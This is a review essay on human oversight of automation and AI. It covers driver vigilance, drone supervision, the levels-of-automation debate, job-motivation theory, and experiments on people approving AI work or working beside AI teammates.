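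The finding about situation awareness seems at odds with the 1995 result. In the navigation task, people who gave up control understood less of the situation. In the later experiment, people understood more when the computer did the choosing, perhaps because they had more attention left for the displays. Taken at face value, the results suggest that the radar controller would be better off with software that picks a plan and leaves her to issue the clearances than with software that sends clearances straight to the cockpit. Thirty people doing an artificial task is limited evidence for that, but it does suggest that "how much automation" is too crude a question.

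### Drivers who watch the car

Many similar experiments have studied partially automated cars. The car keeps its speed, its distance or its lane, and the driver has to watch and step in when it fails to respond properly. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviewed 20 papers on how well drivers sustain attention, excluding studies that gave drivers another activity or allowed them to find one.

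Drivers generally reported being less engaged after a period of partial automation than before it. In one study, some people drove without automation and others could choose to switch it on. Engagement fell in both groups, but more among those who used the automation. Drivers also reported more mind-wandering after automated driving than after manual driving.

Drivers using automation often rate their workload lower than when driving manually, even though people in laboratory vigilance tasks rate theirs near the top of the same scale. This may be because a driver with the automation on has fewer events to judge than someone inspecting a signal every two seconds. However, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies find that partial automation leaves drivers with an unsuitable level of workload,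 while others find about the same workload as in manual driving.

About half of the studies that McWilliams and Ward list include manual driving for comparison. The others can show that drivers become less attentive during an automated drive, but not that automation is the cause, because a person steering down a simulated motorway for 40 minutes might also become less attentive.

Most of the studies test drivers' readiness by staging an emergency. The automation switches itself off, fails to detect an obstacle or signals the driver to take control, and the researchers time the response. These emergencies are so frequent that the results are hard to apply to real roads. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of a more highly automated car in which drivers had to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 70 miles an hour, that is once every two to four hours, while the longest drive in their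 list lasted one hour. One study fitted ten critical events into ten minutes, and another fitted 15 into 40. Drivers who meet an emergency every few minutes will be looking out for the next one, so these studies probably overstate how ready drivers would be on real roads.

Nine studies staged a single event per driver, which is much closer to a real surprise. However, this gives only one response per driver, and response times vary a lot from person to person. Three of these studies used more than 160 drivers each, but most of the others had between 20 and 70. Even a single emergency may not much surprise people who have volunteered for a study of automated cars.

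Situation awareness also depends on what drivers do with their spare attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviews research on cars that control only speed and distance, and on cars that also steer. Drivers who used the automation while occupied with something unrelated to driving had worse situation awareness than in manual driving. Such distraction is easier in cars that steer themselves, because drivers who still have to steer must keep looking at the road. Some of the harm that seems to come from monitoring may therefore come from the phone or film that monitoring leaves room for. Researchers will miss this effect if they ban such distractions, but if they allow them, they can't easily separate it from the effect of boredom.

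### Four hours with almost nothing to do

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports a four-hour experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Operators had to give input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and the researchers allowed every distraction they could think of. Hart's master's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010), gives a fuller account of what is evidently the same experiment.

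Thirty-nine people took part, three at a time, but software failures made the data from nine of them unusable. Each operator supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The operator told the system where to search and approved its plans, and the software decided which vehicle went where. Hart slowed the vehicles so that one took nearly an hour to cross the map, and released only one hidden target per hour. Each operator had a second screen with internet access, as well as magazines, snacks, a phone and two other people to talk to.

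Hart expected the three groups to be busy for 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the time, but the required tasks filled only about 2 per cent. All three groups were still busy for about 11 per cent of the time, because they ordered extra searches and asked for new plans that nobody required, much as the nine students in the later experiment did.

Hart then coded the videos of each session. On average, people spent 34 per cent of the time focused on the task, 22 per cent doing something else with their eyes still on the screen, and 44 per cent not attending to the task at all. They spent most of that 44 per cent on things such as phones, email, homework and books. Time away from the task ranged from 7 per cent of the session for the least distracted person to 79 per cent for the most distracted. Focus declined over the first hours and then levelled off.

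The effect on reaction times is less clear. Mastracchio and colleagues write that reaction times "generally decreased across the 4 h". Read literally, this means people got faster, the opposite of the usual vigilance decrement. But the same sentence lists this alongside their declining ability to stay focused, so it could also mean that their responses got worse. Hart reports a different pattern, in which people with more required work responded more slowly to messages and prompts, even though they were hardly overloaded.

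The best performer was a 19-year-old student with no military experience, who stayed focused for 75 per cent of the session. The runner-up, a 28-year-old man with military experience, finished only 1 per cent behind, according to Mastracchio and colleagues, although he spent about two hours in a political argument with another participant. Hart reports that he was distracted for 37 per cent of the session, while Mastracchio and colleagues report almost a third. Mkrtchyan and colleagues give 45 per cent, apparently because they swapped his focused and distracted shares. During the argument he turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour. Whenever he did, the woman he was arguing with turned to a project on her own laptop. She did not finish in the top eight.

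The experiment doesn't support the claim in MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* that operators performed better with a little distraction. Nobody was assigned to be distracted, and the evidence for a benefit comes from a few people who did well despite being distracted. Across the whole group, people who focused more tended to perform better, though the correlation was modest (0.37) and just short of the conventional threshold for significance. The people who were worst at destroying targets were distracted 56 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the best. A more defensible reading is that frequent glances are enough when a new target appears only once an hour and stays there until found. They might not be enough for a problem that develops in 30 seconds.

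People who interacted more with the system found and destroyed targets faster, but they tracked them less well because their interventions interrupted software that tracked well when left alone. Trying to keep supervisors alert by giving them more to do may therefore worsen some parts of their performance.

Hart compared the results with an earlier experiment in which people were busy for 30 to 70 per cent of the time. Under low workload, more than a third of the participants destroyed every hostile target, while five destroyed none. In the busier experiment, nobody destroyed all of the targets or none of them. The comparison is rough, because the busy sessions lasted only ten minutes and had five hostile targets instead of two. The results still fit the large differences in attention, and they suggest that an average can be a poor predictor of how a particular supervisor will cope with a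 quiet shift.

This experiment had no condition with manual control of the vehicles, so it shows how people behave when they have little to do, but not how much of that behavior is due to automation. It also did not require anyone to take over from failed software. Four hours is long for a laboratory experiment, but Hart notes that real missions last 8 to 12 hours. The volunteers could also win $250, an incentive to persevere that may weaken after many shifts.

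### Does more automation mean worse recovery?

Many researchers have concluded from experiments like these that, in general, more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but leaves people less aware of what is going on and less able to cope when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and ranked the results, treating those that did not differ significantly as ties. They then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to +1. With more automation, routine performance improved (an average of 0.51), while performance after a failure (−0.34) and situation awareness (−0.29) got worse. Workload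 fell slightly (−0.24), though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Performance after a failure and situation awareness seemed most likely to suffer when automation went beyond helping people interpret information and began choosing actions for them.

Only nine of the 18 experiments measured recovery, and three of those account for most of the average decline. The other six found small effects, no effect or, in one case, an improvement.

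Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object to applying the rule to complex workplaces. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. They set out the results of those four and added an experiment of their own with licensed nuclear power plant operators. With more automation, the results were as follows:

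| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, outside their own specialism | Worse | Not reported | Not reported | No difference |
| Active-duty military personnel, futuristic scenarios | No difference | Not reported | Not reported | No difference |
| Air traffic controllers | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |
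| Airline pilots | Better | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Nuclear power plant operators | No difference | Not reported | No difference | Better |

The results in the table conflict with the rule. More automation improved routine performance in only one of the five experiments and never reduced situation awareness. In the nuclear simulator, awareness improved as the computer took over more of the operators' procedures. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the rule may work for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but has little predictive value for complex jobs.

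The central claim concerns what happens when automation fails, but only Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiment with air traffic controllers tested it with professionals. Its finding of no difference is weak evidence that there is none, because the method counts any nonsignificant difference as zero. Experiments with professionals also tend to be small, since their time is expensive, so they can easily miss moderate effects. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that the claimed harm is unproven in complex work, but not that it is absent.

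The 2001 experiment on Free Flight, which was not part of the meta-analysis, found that certified controllers were slower when they only monitored. It compared controlling with monitoring, whereas most of the disputed studies compare one degree of automation with another. Removing people from a task altogether may do harm even if moving them up a level or two of automation does not.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels of automation are a useful idea. They quote a Federal Aviation Administration working group, which found that several airlines had defined levels for their crews and then dropped them. Pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit a single scale. Jamieson describes a workshop where an engineer asked an oil-drilling industry audience whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did.

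Their paper answered David Kaber, who had also questioned how well the evidence supported these models but wanted to refine and keep them until something better came along. Christopher Wickens, who worked on the meta-analysis, also replied to Kaber. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others could meet some of his concerns. This reply defends the model's usefulness to designers more than it adds evidence about professionals. The rule is still widely used, and Johnson (2025) cites the meta-analysis for "clear trade-offs" without mentioning the shortage of professional participants.

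A decisive experiment would be hard to run. It would need long sessions, a failure that nobody expected, and enough experienced operators to detect a moderate effect from one failure each. Professionals usually expect something to go wrong in a full-scale simulator, because practising for emergencies is one of its main purposes.

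## What happens to motivation when people only approve or oversee

The simulator experiments mostly measured what people noticed and how quickly they reacted, but a supervisor can do well at both and still find the job not worth doing. Two theories that predate AI assistants suggest that people will have less intrinsic motivation, the desire to do a task because it is interesting or satisfying in itself, when their job shrinks to approving and overseeing. Experiments with AI writing tools give these theories some support, but surveys of office workers mostly suggest the opposite.

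### Scoring a job

In the 1970s, companies were "enriching" jobs by giving workers more varied tasks and more responsibility, with little idea why this sometimes worked and sometimes didn't. Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, proposed an explanation called the job characteristics model. They argued that people feel good about their work when they learn that they personally have done well at something they care about, and that this feeling encourages them to keep trying.

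For that to happen, people must find the work meaningful, feel responsible for the results and know what the results are. Work becomes meaningful when it needs a variety of skills, forms a recognisable whole or matters to other people. Autonomy makes people feel responsible, and feedback tells them how they are doing. Hackman and Oldham combined these five characteristics into one score:

motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

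Workers rate each characteristic from 1 to 7, so the score can run from 1 to 343. The formula averages the first three because a high rating on one can make up for a low rating on another. A worker who tightens nuts on aircraft brakes is more likely to find the job meaningful than one who fills boxes with paper clips, even if neither job needs much skill. The formula then multiplies that average by autonomy and by feedback, so a very low rating on either one greatly lowers the score.

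The ratings below are invented. They describe the radar controller's job before the planning software arrives and afterwards, when she mainly approves its plans.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Controller | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | The job calls for different activities and skills | 6 | 3 |
| Task identity | The person does a whole piece of work, from beginning to end | 6 | 4 |
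| Task significance | The job has a large effect on other people | 7 | 7 |
| Autonomy | The person decides when and how to do the work | 6 | 3 |
| Feedback | Doing the work shows the person how well they are doing it | 6 | 3 |
| Motivating potential | | 228 | 42 |

The controller's score is (6 + 6 + 7)/3 × 6 × 6 = 228, and the supervisor's is (3 + 4 + 7)/3 × 3 × 3 = 42. Significance stays at 7 because the passengers matter as much as before. Feedback drops because the supervisor can now learn from a smooth evening that the software works, but not whether her approval made any difference.

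The score is meant to predict something slightly different from intrinsic motivation. Hackman and Oldham asked workers whether they felt satisfied when they did the job well and unhappy when they did it badly, and a supervisor could answer yes to both and still find the task dull. As they expected, the score correlated more strongly with this kind of motivation among workers who most wanted to grow and learn at work (0.52) than among those who wanted it least (0.27). Even in the second group, workers in higher-scoring jobs tended to be more motivated.

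### How well the model has stood up

Hackman and Oldham tested the model on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations. The score correlated at 0.48 with motivation and 0.58 with satisfaction with opportunities to grow, but only at 0.24 with managers' ratings of performance. Some of that gap may arise because employees described their jobs and their feelings on the same questionnaire, which tends to make the answers agree, while managers rated performance separately.

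When Hackman and Oldham summed the five ratings, the total predicted motivation slightly better than their formula, which multiplies ratings (0.51 against 0.46), and it also predicted both kinds of satisfaction slightly better. They thought the differences too small to matter. They also warned that multiplying magnifies errors in the ratings and that rating scales rarely justify it, because a 1 on such a scale does not mean "none". If the workers in the example had rated the same jobs from 0 to 6, the controller would score 133 and the supervisor 15, a ninefold gap instead of a fivefold one.

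*A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model* (Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust, 2001) later also found no good case for multiplying the scores and recommended adding them. It drew partly on Fried and Ferris's review of nearly 200 studies. One study of 94 nursing employees favoured multiplying, but only for detecting whether the model works differently for different people, and a larger study of 1,193 workers in Ontario did not confirm this.

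The radar controller's result depends heavily on whether her scores are added or multiplied. Her total falls from 31 to 20 out of 35, a loss of about a third, while her score under the multiplicative formula falls by more than four fifths. The choice also affects which improvements look most worthwhile. Raising her feedback from 3 to 6 would double the multiplied score to 84, while raising skill variety by the same amount would increase it only to 51. Either change would add the same amount to the sum. A manager who trusted the formula would put the whole budget into feedback, which the evidence doesn't support.

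Other parts of the model have even weaker support. Researchers have often failed to find five distinct characteristics in workers' answers. In one sample of 6,930 employees, variety, significance and autonomy merged into one characteristic. Boonzaier and colleagues also found that the three states of mind do not link the characteristics to the outcomes in the way the model requires. Hackman and Oldham had already noticed that responsibility depended about equally on all five characteristics, when, under the model, it should have depended on autonomy.

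The evidence still supports the model's broad claim that people in varied, autonomous jobs with clear feedback are more satisfied and motivated. When a job changes, workers' ratings of it also change in the expected direction. The links to performance are very weak, with correlations between 0 and 0.13 in the Fried and Ferris review. The model therefore gives some reason to think that the radar controller will like her new job less, but almost no reason to think that she will do it worse. Most of the evidence also comes from comparing people in different jobs, whereas she is one person whose job has changed.

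### Three needs, and which ones supervision threatens

The five characteristics leave out colleagues, although the model's questionnaire covers them. Self-determination theory makes them central. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the theory holds that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, the sense of acting by one's own choice; competence, the sense of being effective; and relatedness, the sense of connection with other people. Work that meets these needs lets people act out of interest or because the work fits their values. If work frustrates these needs, people act under pressure, and their well-being and performance suffer.

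In theory, supervision threatens autonomy most, because the machine now produces the options. The sense of competence should suffer too, since success is due to the software and the supervisor's own skills go unused. Relatedness should be unaffected unless a colleague leaves or the people the work serves become more distant.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a rather different experience among eight university tutors. They taught a statistics course in which 159 students used an AI learning assistant. For three months, each tutor also read logs of the students' conversations with the assistant and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. One of the researchers sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings, and the team ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

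The tutors mostly had enough autonomy. They chose how to go about the reviews, and some made up their own guidelines. Competence was a bigger problem because they could not tell whether their comments had any effect. Their doubts were largely justified, since the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first, and the researchers used the feedback only once in three months, to revise the assistant's instructions. Oversight differed most from ordinary tutoring in relatedness. Several tutors felt that reading anonymous logs cut them off from the students, and they valued the job because it let them help students.

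The tutors also called oversight "boring" and "tedious", and one complained that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", yet on the questionnaires they rated it about as stimulating as tutoring. Eight tutors are too few to settle which answer to believe. They also kept teaching, so oversight was added to a job they liked, and they did not have to make quick decisions. A controller with thirty aircraft and a plan awaiting approval has much less freedom in how she works, and the threat to her autonomy may be as serious as the theory suggests.

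Boredom probably also depends on which cases people have to review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports that workshop participants found it boring and tiring to re-check straightforward AI outputs, such as marks for routine exam answers, but were more engaged by ambiguous or extreme ones. They also saw a point in saving students from failing an exam unjustly. Better AI may therefore not make oversight more pleasant, because a more reliable system presumably produces more straightforward cases.

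### Going back to work without the AI

The most widely reported experiments on AI and motivation studied collaboration with AI, which is slightly different from only approving or overseeing its work. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with a total of 3,562 people. Participants did common office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, drafting an email or reviewing a subordinate's performance. According to Fortune (2025), some used ChatGPT for their first task and then did a second unaided, while others did both unaided.

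The AI improved people's work on the first task, but the improvement did not carry over to the second. When people moved from working with the AI to working alone, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11 per cent and their boredom rose by an average of 20 per cent, according to the team's article for managers, reprinted as the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*. Motivation and boredom stayed about the same among people who had never used the AI.

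Motivation fell when people stopped using AI, so the experiments measure the effect of the switch and do not show that working with AI is itself demotivating. They are even weaker evidence about supervision, because the participants wrote with the AI and did not oversee it.

People felt less in control while they used the AI and regained that feeling when they worked alone. Self-determination theory would predict that motivation recovers along with control, but it dropped.

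Wu and colleagues suggest that the AI takes over the demanding parts of a task, which are often the interesting ones, and that people notice the contrast when they return to solo work. This doesn't quite fit, because the second task gave people the demanding parts back, which should have been a relief if losing them had made the work dull. Perhaps people found it tedious to write an email by hand just after the AI had helped them write something similar. The AI would then have made ordinary effort feel worse by comparison, without making the first task less enjoyable. Both explanations predict the same fall in motivation after the switch, but they differ over whether people enjoyed the first task less with the AI than without it.

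Either way, the result matters for supervisory control because people have to do the work by hand when the automation fails. The radar controller might have little desire to do the work herself when the software is down. Bainbridge's night-shift operators, however, chose to switch their plant to manual. They had years of skill to enjoy and a long, empty shift to fill, while the people in these experiments were writing a Facebook post.

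### Approving a story that someone else wrote

One recent experiment comes much closer to comparing supervision with other ways of working. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT on the next, in sessions of 105 minutes. For the second story they randomly assigned each student to one of three arrangements:

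- The AI came up with the idea, outlined, drafted and edited the story. The student could prompt it and accept or reject what it produced, but was told not to add ideas.
- The student came up with the idea and the outline. The AI then drafted and edited, and the student approved or rejected its work.
- The student and the AI worked together at every stage.

The students who could only approve the AI's work rated the process as less flexible than writing alone. Their average rating fell from 5.10 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale, and the other two groups showed no comparable fall. They were also less satisfied with the AI's help, although they credited it with more of the story. In essays written afterwards, they expressed less pride in the result and a weaker sense of partnership with the AI. One student felt "super removed from the content of the story".

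These results are weaker than they look. The fall from 5.10 to 4.31 is between the same students' ratings on two days, and everyone wrote without AI first, so practice, tiredness or the novelty of ChatGPT could have affected the second rating. Hosanagar and Ahn also used a stricter model that compared the change in each group while allowing for differences between individual students. In that model, the gaps in satisfaction and flexibility were in the same direction, but none was statistically significant.

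The findings on pride and partnership come from 270 essays that a language model sorted by theme, and a human coder checked 54 of them. Testing ten themes made a chance finding more likely. After correction for this, the difference in partnership remained statistically significant, but the difference in pride narrowly did not. The groups did not clearly differ in how often they complained about losing authorship or their own voice, though one might have expected this to be the main grievance.

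The students also used GPT-3.5, a model several generations out of date. Some students in the approval group called its stories "generic" and "flat", and readers' ratings of quality changed less favourably for this group than for the students who worked with the AI throughout. The approval group may therefore have felt little pride because the stories were poor, rather than because they had contributed little to them. Approving a much better model's work might be more pleasant, but it might also leave students with nothing to object to and even less to feel proud of. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the differences in satisfaction to persist as AI improves, because people want to exercise judgement and feel ownership. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

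The students who planned their own stories also spent the drafting and editing stages approving or rejecting what the AI wrote, yet they showed no loss of flexibility, pride or partnership comparable to the approval group's. Their role resembled that of Sheridan's supervisor, who plans and instructs before monitoring, while the approval group did only the last part of that cycle. All three groups took about the same time, so letting people set the direction did not noticeably slow the work. If the pattern holds outside creative writing, the radar controller would mind approving plans less after first deciding what they should aim for.

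### Why surveys find the opposite

Several studies link AI to more engagement with work. Sun, Hu and Su (2026), in *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age*, surveyed 516 knowledge workers in China three times, two weeks apart. Those who collaborated more with AI were more engaged, partly because they found their work more meaningful and felt more confident about their creative ability. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 360 employees three times and found that those who used AI more felt better at work. The researchers attributed this to greater meaning and engagement. In education, *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites experiments in which students' motivation rose more with AI-assisted teaching than with conventional methods.

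Creative workers recall less intrinsic motivation for work they made with AI than for work they made alone. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked people to recall one piece of each. Among 201 Americans, intrinsic motivation averaged 4.93 for the solo work and 4.08 for the AI-assisted work. Among 250 people in Britain, the averages were 4.81 and 4.21.

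| Study | What people did with the AI | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Wrote with it, then worked alone | Motivation and boredom after the switch | Less motivation, more boredom |
| Hosanagar and Ahn | Approved a story it had planned and written | Flexibility, satisfaction, pride and partnership | Lower, but few firm differences between groups |
| Carson and colleagues | Made creative work of their own choosing | Reasons for making it, as recalled later | Less intrinsic motivation |
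| Faas and colleagues | Reviewed its conversations with students | Workshop discussions and questionnaires | Dull, with little sense of competence or connection |
| Sun and colleagues | Collaborated with it at work | Engagement with the job | More engagement |
| Zhang and colleagues | Used it at work | Well-being, meaning and engagement | All higher |

The surveys and the other studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Work engagement means vigour, dedication and absorption in the job as a whole. An employee could be more engaged overall because AI has taken over the paperwork, and still be bored while checking the AI's work. Both sets of findings could therefore be right.

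The surveys also provide limited evidence of cause and effect. Sun and colleagues measured engagement only in the last round, so they could not see whether it had risen. Employees who were already keen may be the ones who take up AI and get the most out of it. The study defines collaboration as having four parts, one of which is its results, including employees' satisfaction. If the questionnaire follows that definition, people who like their work will automatically score higher on collaboration. The researchers also recruited through participants' own contacts, which can easily produce a sample of people with similar views.

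In the recall studies, by contrast, people decided for themselves which projects to give to AI, and may have chosen those they cared about least. Carson and colleagues measured motivation by asking why people had made the work, with reasons such as learning something new or expressing their true selves. Someone who uses AI for a birthday invitation but paints a portrait by hand will report different reasons for the two, and AI may not have caused the difference. The American participants also reported less interest in money and recognition for their AI-assisted work, which suggests that those projects mattered less to them, though the British participants showed no such gap.

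Differences in role explain more. The surveys cover people who actively use AI, while the more negative findings are clearest where people mainly approve or check its work. *The New Social Image* (2026) cites research in which AI made a job more meaningful when it acted as a teammate and less meaningful when it acted as a superior. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of supervisory, advisory and interactive arrangements, in which people were more satisfied with the work when they worked directly with the AI and took part in decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, also links motivation to whether workers have a say in how they use AI or must follow a rigid workflow. Of the studies in the table, however, only Hosanagar and Ahn changed the role while keeping the task and the AI the same, and their strongest result on this point concerns a sense of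 partnership in students' essays. Role is the best single explanation, but there is little evidence for it.

One result suggests that people can be more satisfied with less say over their work. *The New Social Image* describes a 2023 study in which people felt more capable and were more satisfied when an AI system decided which tasks to pass to them, whether or not they knew about the arrangement. This may be because the AI gave them cases they could handle.

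The effect on motivation also depends on the task, mainly on what work the AI takes away. Writing a story is personal, and Hosanagar and Ahn suggest that approval may suit routine work that never gave anyone much satisfaction. The tutors' complaints show that checking routine output can be dull, but the tutors had not given up work they enjoyed to do it. *The New Social Image* also describes employees who found their jobs more meaningful when they could spend more time giving emotional support, but less satisfying when AI took over the simple tasks that had let them catch their breath. The radar controller could face the same trade-off if the software handles every routine crossing and leaves her to deal with the thunderstorms.

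## Experiments in which a machine takes a colleague's place

The experiments on motivation mostly changed one person's desk work. The radar controller also loses the planner who sat beside her, and a separate line of research studies the loss of a teammate. Researchers replace one member of a team with a machine, keep the other members' jobs roughly the same, and compare the new team with an all-human one. A team in which a machine fills a place that a person could fill is called a human-AI team.

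How much human contact is lost depends on the size of the team. When a machine replaces one member of a pair, the other has no colleague left to talk to. In a team of three, the remaining two can still talk to each other, and may do so more or less than before. The radar controller is mostly in the first situation, though she still talks to pilots and to controllers in neighbouring sectors.

Most participants in these experiments worked alongside the machine rather than supervising it, so the results are more informative about team exchange than about watching and approving.

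### One partner of two

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 976 people worked in human pairs and 1,258 worked with an AI agent. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many display ads as it could for a think tank's annual report, with the chance of a $100 prize. Partners shared a workspace for the text and images, with a chat beside it. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could do everything a human partner could except submit an ad.

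Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was a person. Of those paired with an AI, 94.5 per cent identified it as one. In the human pairs, only 57.4 per cent believed their partner was human, and the rest suspected a machine or were undecided. Someone who thinks their partner may be a bot probably makes less small talk, so these pairs may have been less sociable than real colleagues would be.

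People with an AI partner sent 56 per cent more messages than people in human pairs. The share of social and emotional messages, such as apologising for a delay or telling a partner not to worry about it, was 23 per cent higher in human pairs. Together, these figures imply that people with an AI partner sent roughly a quarter more social messages (1.56 / 1.23 ≈ 1.27), which made up a smaller share of their total because they also sent many more instructions. This is a rough calculation from averages, and a language model classified the messages, but it suggests that people remained sociable when their partner was software.

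People working with an AI also made 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text than people in human pairs. The AI wrote about 58 per cent of the text, whereas each partner's share in the human pairs averages 50 per cent by definition. People steered the work through messages instead of doing it themselves, which Ju and Aral call delegation. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to supervisory control.

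The AI teams made 50 per cent more ads per worker but about a quarter fewer per team, with half the human labour. Ju and Aral's totals imply about 5.8 ads for each person with an AI and about 3.9 for each person in a human pair, or 7.7 per pair. Independent raters scored the AI teams' text slightly higher and their images slightly lower. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, the two kinds performed about equally well overall. The AI teams' ads were also more alike, which is a drawback if the second person is there to contribute different ideas.

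Nobody in the experiment worked alone, as Ju and Aral acknowledge. Two strangers who have to agree on every headline may slow each other down, and a person alone might have made more than 3.9 ads. So the experiment can't separate the AI's contribution from the effect of no longer having a human partner.

In Ju and Aral's experiment, human pairs who devoted a larger share of their messages to social matters made more ads, about 0.4 more per person for every ten percentage points. Ju and Aral describe human-AI teams that chatted more as less productive, but their coefficients imply a difference of only about half an ad between teams that sent no social messages and teams that sent nothing else. These are correlations, and a pair whose work is going well may have more time to chat.

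### A better player and a worse team

Partners in Ju and Aral's task could divide the work and barely affect each other, but in *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) they had to keep out of each other's way. Each pair had a minute to collect the ingredients for a recipe in a Nintendo game. According to Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board, Performance Drops* (2024), 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds. After the sixth, the researchers replaced one member of some teams with the game's own AI player, which plays better than the vast majority of people. Over the next six rounds, those teams collected an average of three fewer ingredients than the teams that stayed together.

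Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that when a machine took a teammate's place, people became worse at anticipating their partner's movements and bumped into it more often. Low- and medium-skilled teams performed significantly worse, but highly skilled teams did not, perhaps because their routines could accommodate a new kind of player.

The comparison with intact teams mixes two changes, because the new partner was both a machine and a newcomer. People who have just spent six rounds learning a partner's habits will do worse with a stranger. *Super Mario Meets AI* controlled for this by also putting newly hired humans into some teams, but the figure of three ingredients comes from the comparison with teams that stayed together. The loss was largest in the short term, and Roberto (2024), in *What Happens When Your Team Adds an AI Teammate?*,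 writes that performance recovered after several rounds. The loss therefore seems at least partly due to the usual disruption of changing partners.

The human players also collected less themselves after the AI arrived. The researchers warn that workers may defer to a capable machine and try less hard, or lose confidence in their own skills. But a lower score doesn't show lower effort. A player who tries just as hard will still collect less if they keep colliding with a faster partner or if it has already taken the nearest ingredient.

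The findings on trust are clearer. In surveys, participants said they distrusted the AI and were suspicious of it, and more so after playing with it. They disliked working with it even when it outperformed the humans and earned them a larger bonus.

### When two people remain

In larger teams, researchers can observe how a machine affects the people around it. Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and their colleagues ran an early series of these experiments with a simulated drone crew. A pilot, a navigator and a photographer worked together to photograph ground targets, coordinating by typed messages. In a 2018 study, the pilot was software in ten crews, a human novice in another ten, and an experimenter following a script for good coordination in the last ten. Crews with the software pilot did about as well overall as those with a novice, but processed targets less efficiently. The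 experimenter's crews did best.

In related work, the same group found that crews with the software pilot volunteered less information and asked for less. Crews that volunteered more did better. The software could fly the aircraft, but a good crew member also gives the photographer information before she has to ask for it. This pilot predates today's language models, which are much better at conversation, so the result is weak evidence of how a current system would perform.

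In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had teams of three steer a simulated spacecraft through progressively smaller rings. One member controlled left and right, one up and down, and one the speed, and each saw only part of the view. Ten teams consisted of three people. In another 12, an "AI" called Alice controlled the speed, but Alice was really an expert experimenter speaking through a voice changer. This avoided the weaknesses of a real machine, so the experiment mainly tests what happens when people believe that their colleague is a machine.

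The human teams flew through more rings than the teams with Alice. The difference was reliable on the intermediate and hard rings but not on the easy ones. Teams with Alice also talked less often and more briefly. The gap in talking time was already significant on the easy rings, and as the rings shrank, the human teams talked slightly more and the teams with Alice talked less.

Less talk can't fully explain the lower scores, because the teams with Alice also did worse in trials where the researchers banned speech. The participants' own steering may matter more. The two humans pressed their controls more often with Alice than other participants did with a human colleague, although Alice was no more active than a human in the same seat. Qin and colleagues think the humans were making up for failings they believed Alice had.

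After the first session, people rated Alice as less helpful and less of a leader than human participants in the same role. By the third session this difference was negligible, and trust in her had risen. The gap in performance, however, went from not significant in the first session to significant in the second and third, so people can evidently come to trust a teammate without learning to work well with it.

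The physiological measures are hard to interpret. People working with Alice had wider pupils, which the researchers take as a sign of arousal. They also blinked more, which the researchers take as a sign of either lower engagement or higher mental load, two nearly opposite explanations.

The experiment has more serious problems than its size. The human teams took part in a first phase and the teams with Alice in a second. The researchers excluded 13 of the 23 human teams, eight because of technical faults and five because someone did not finish all three sessions, but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. The remaining human teams may have been unusually committed. On the other hand, Alice was an expert and the humans in the same role were novices, which should have favoured the teams with Alice.

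### What it does to the people in the team

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), from Nia Nixon's laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, examined how the remaining people treat each other. It compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team spent 18 minutes discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue in a text chat. The consultant Graffius (2026) summarises the results in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. The AI talked the most and contributed the least new information. The students in its teams were less responsive to each other and reported less belonging and lower status. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued they felt. The effect appeared almost immediately.

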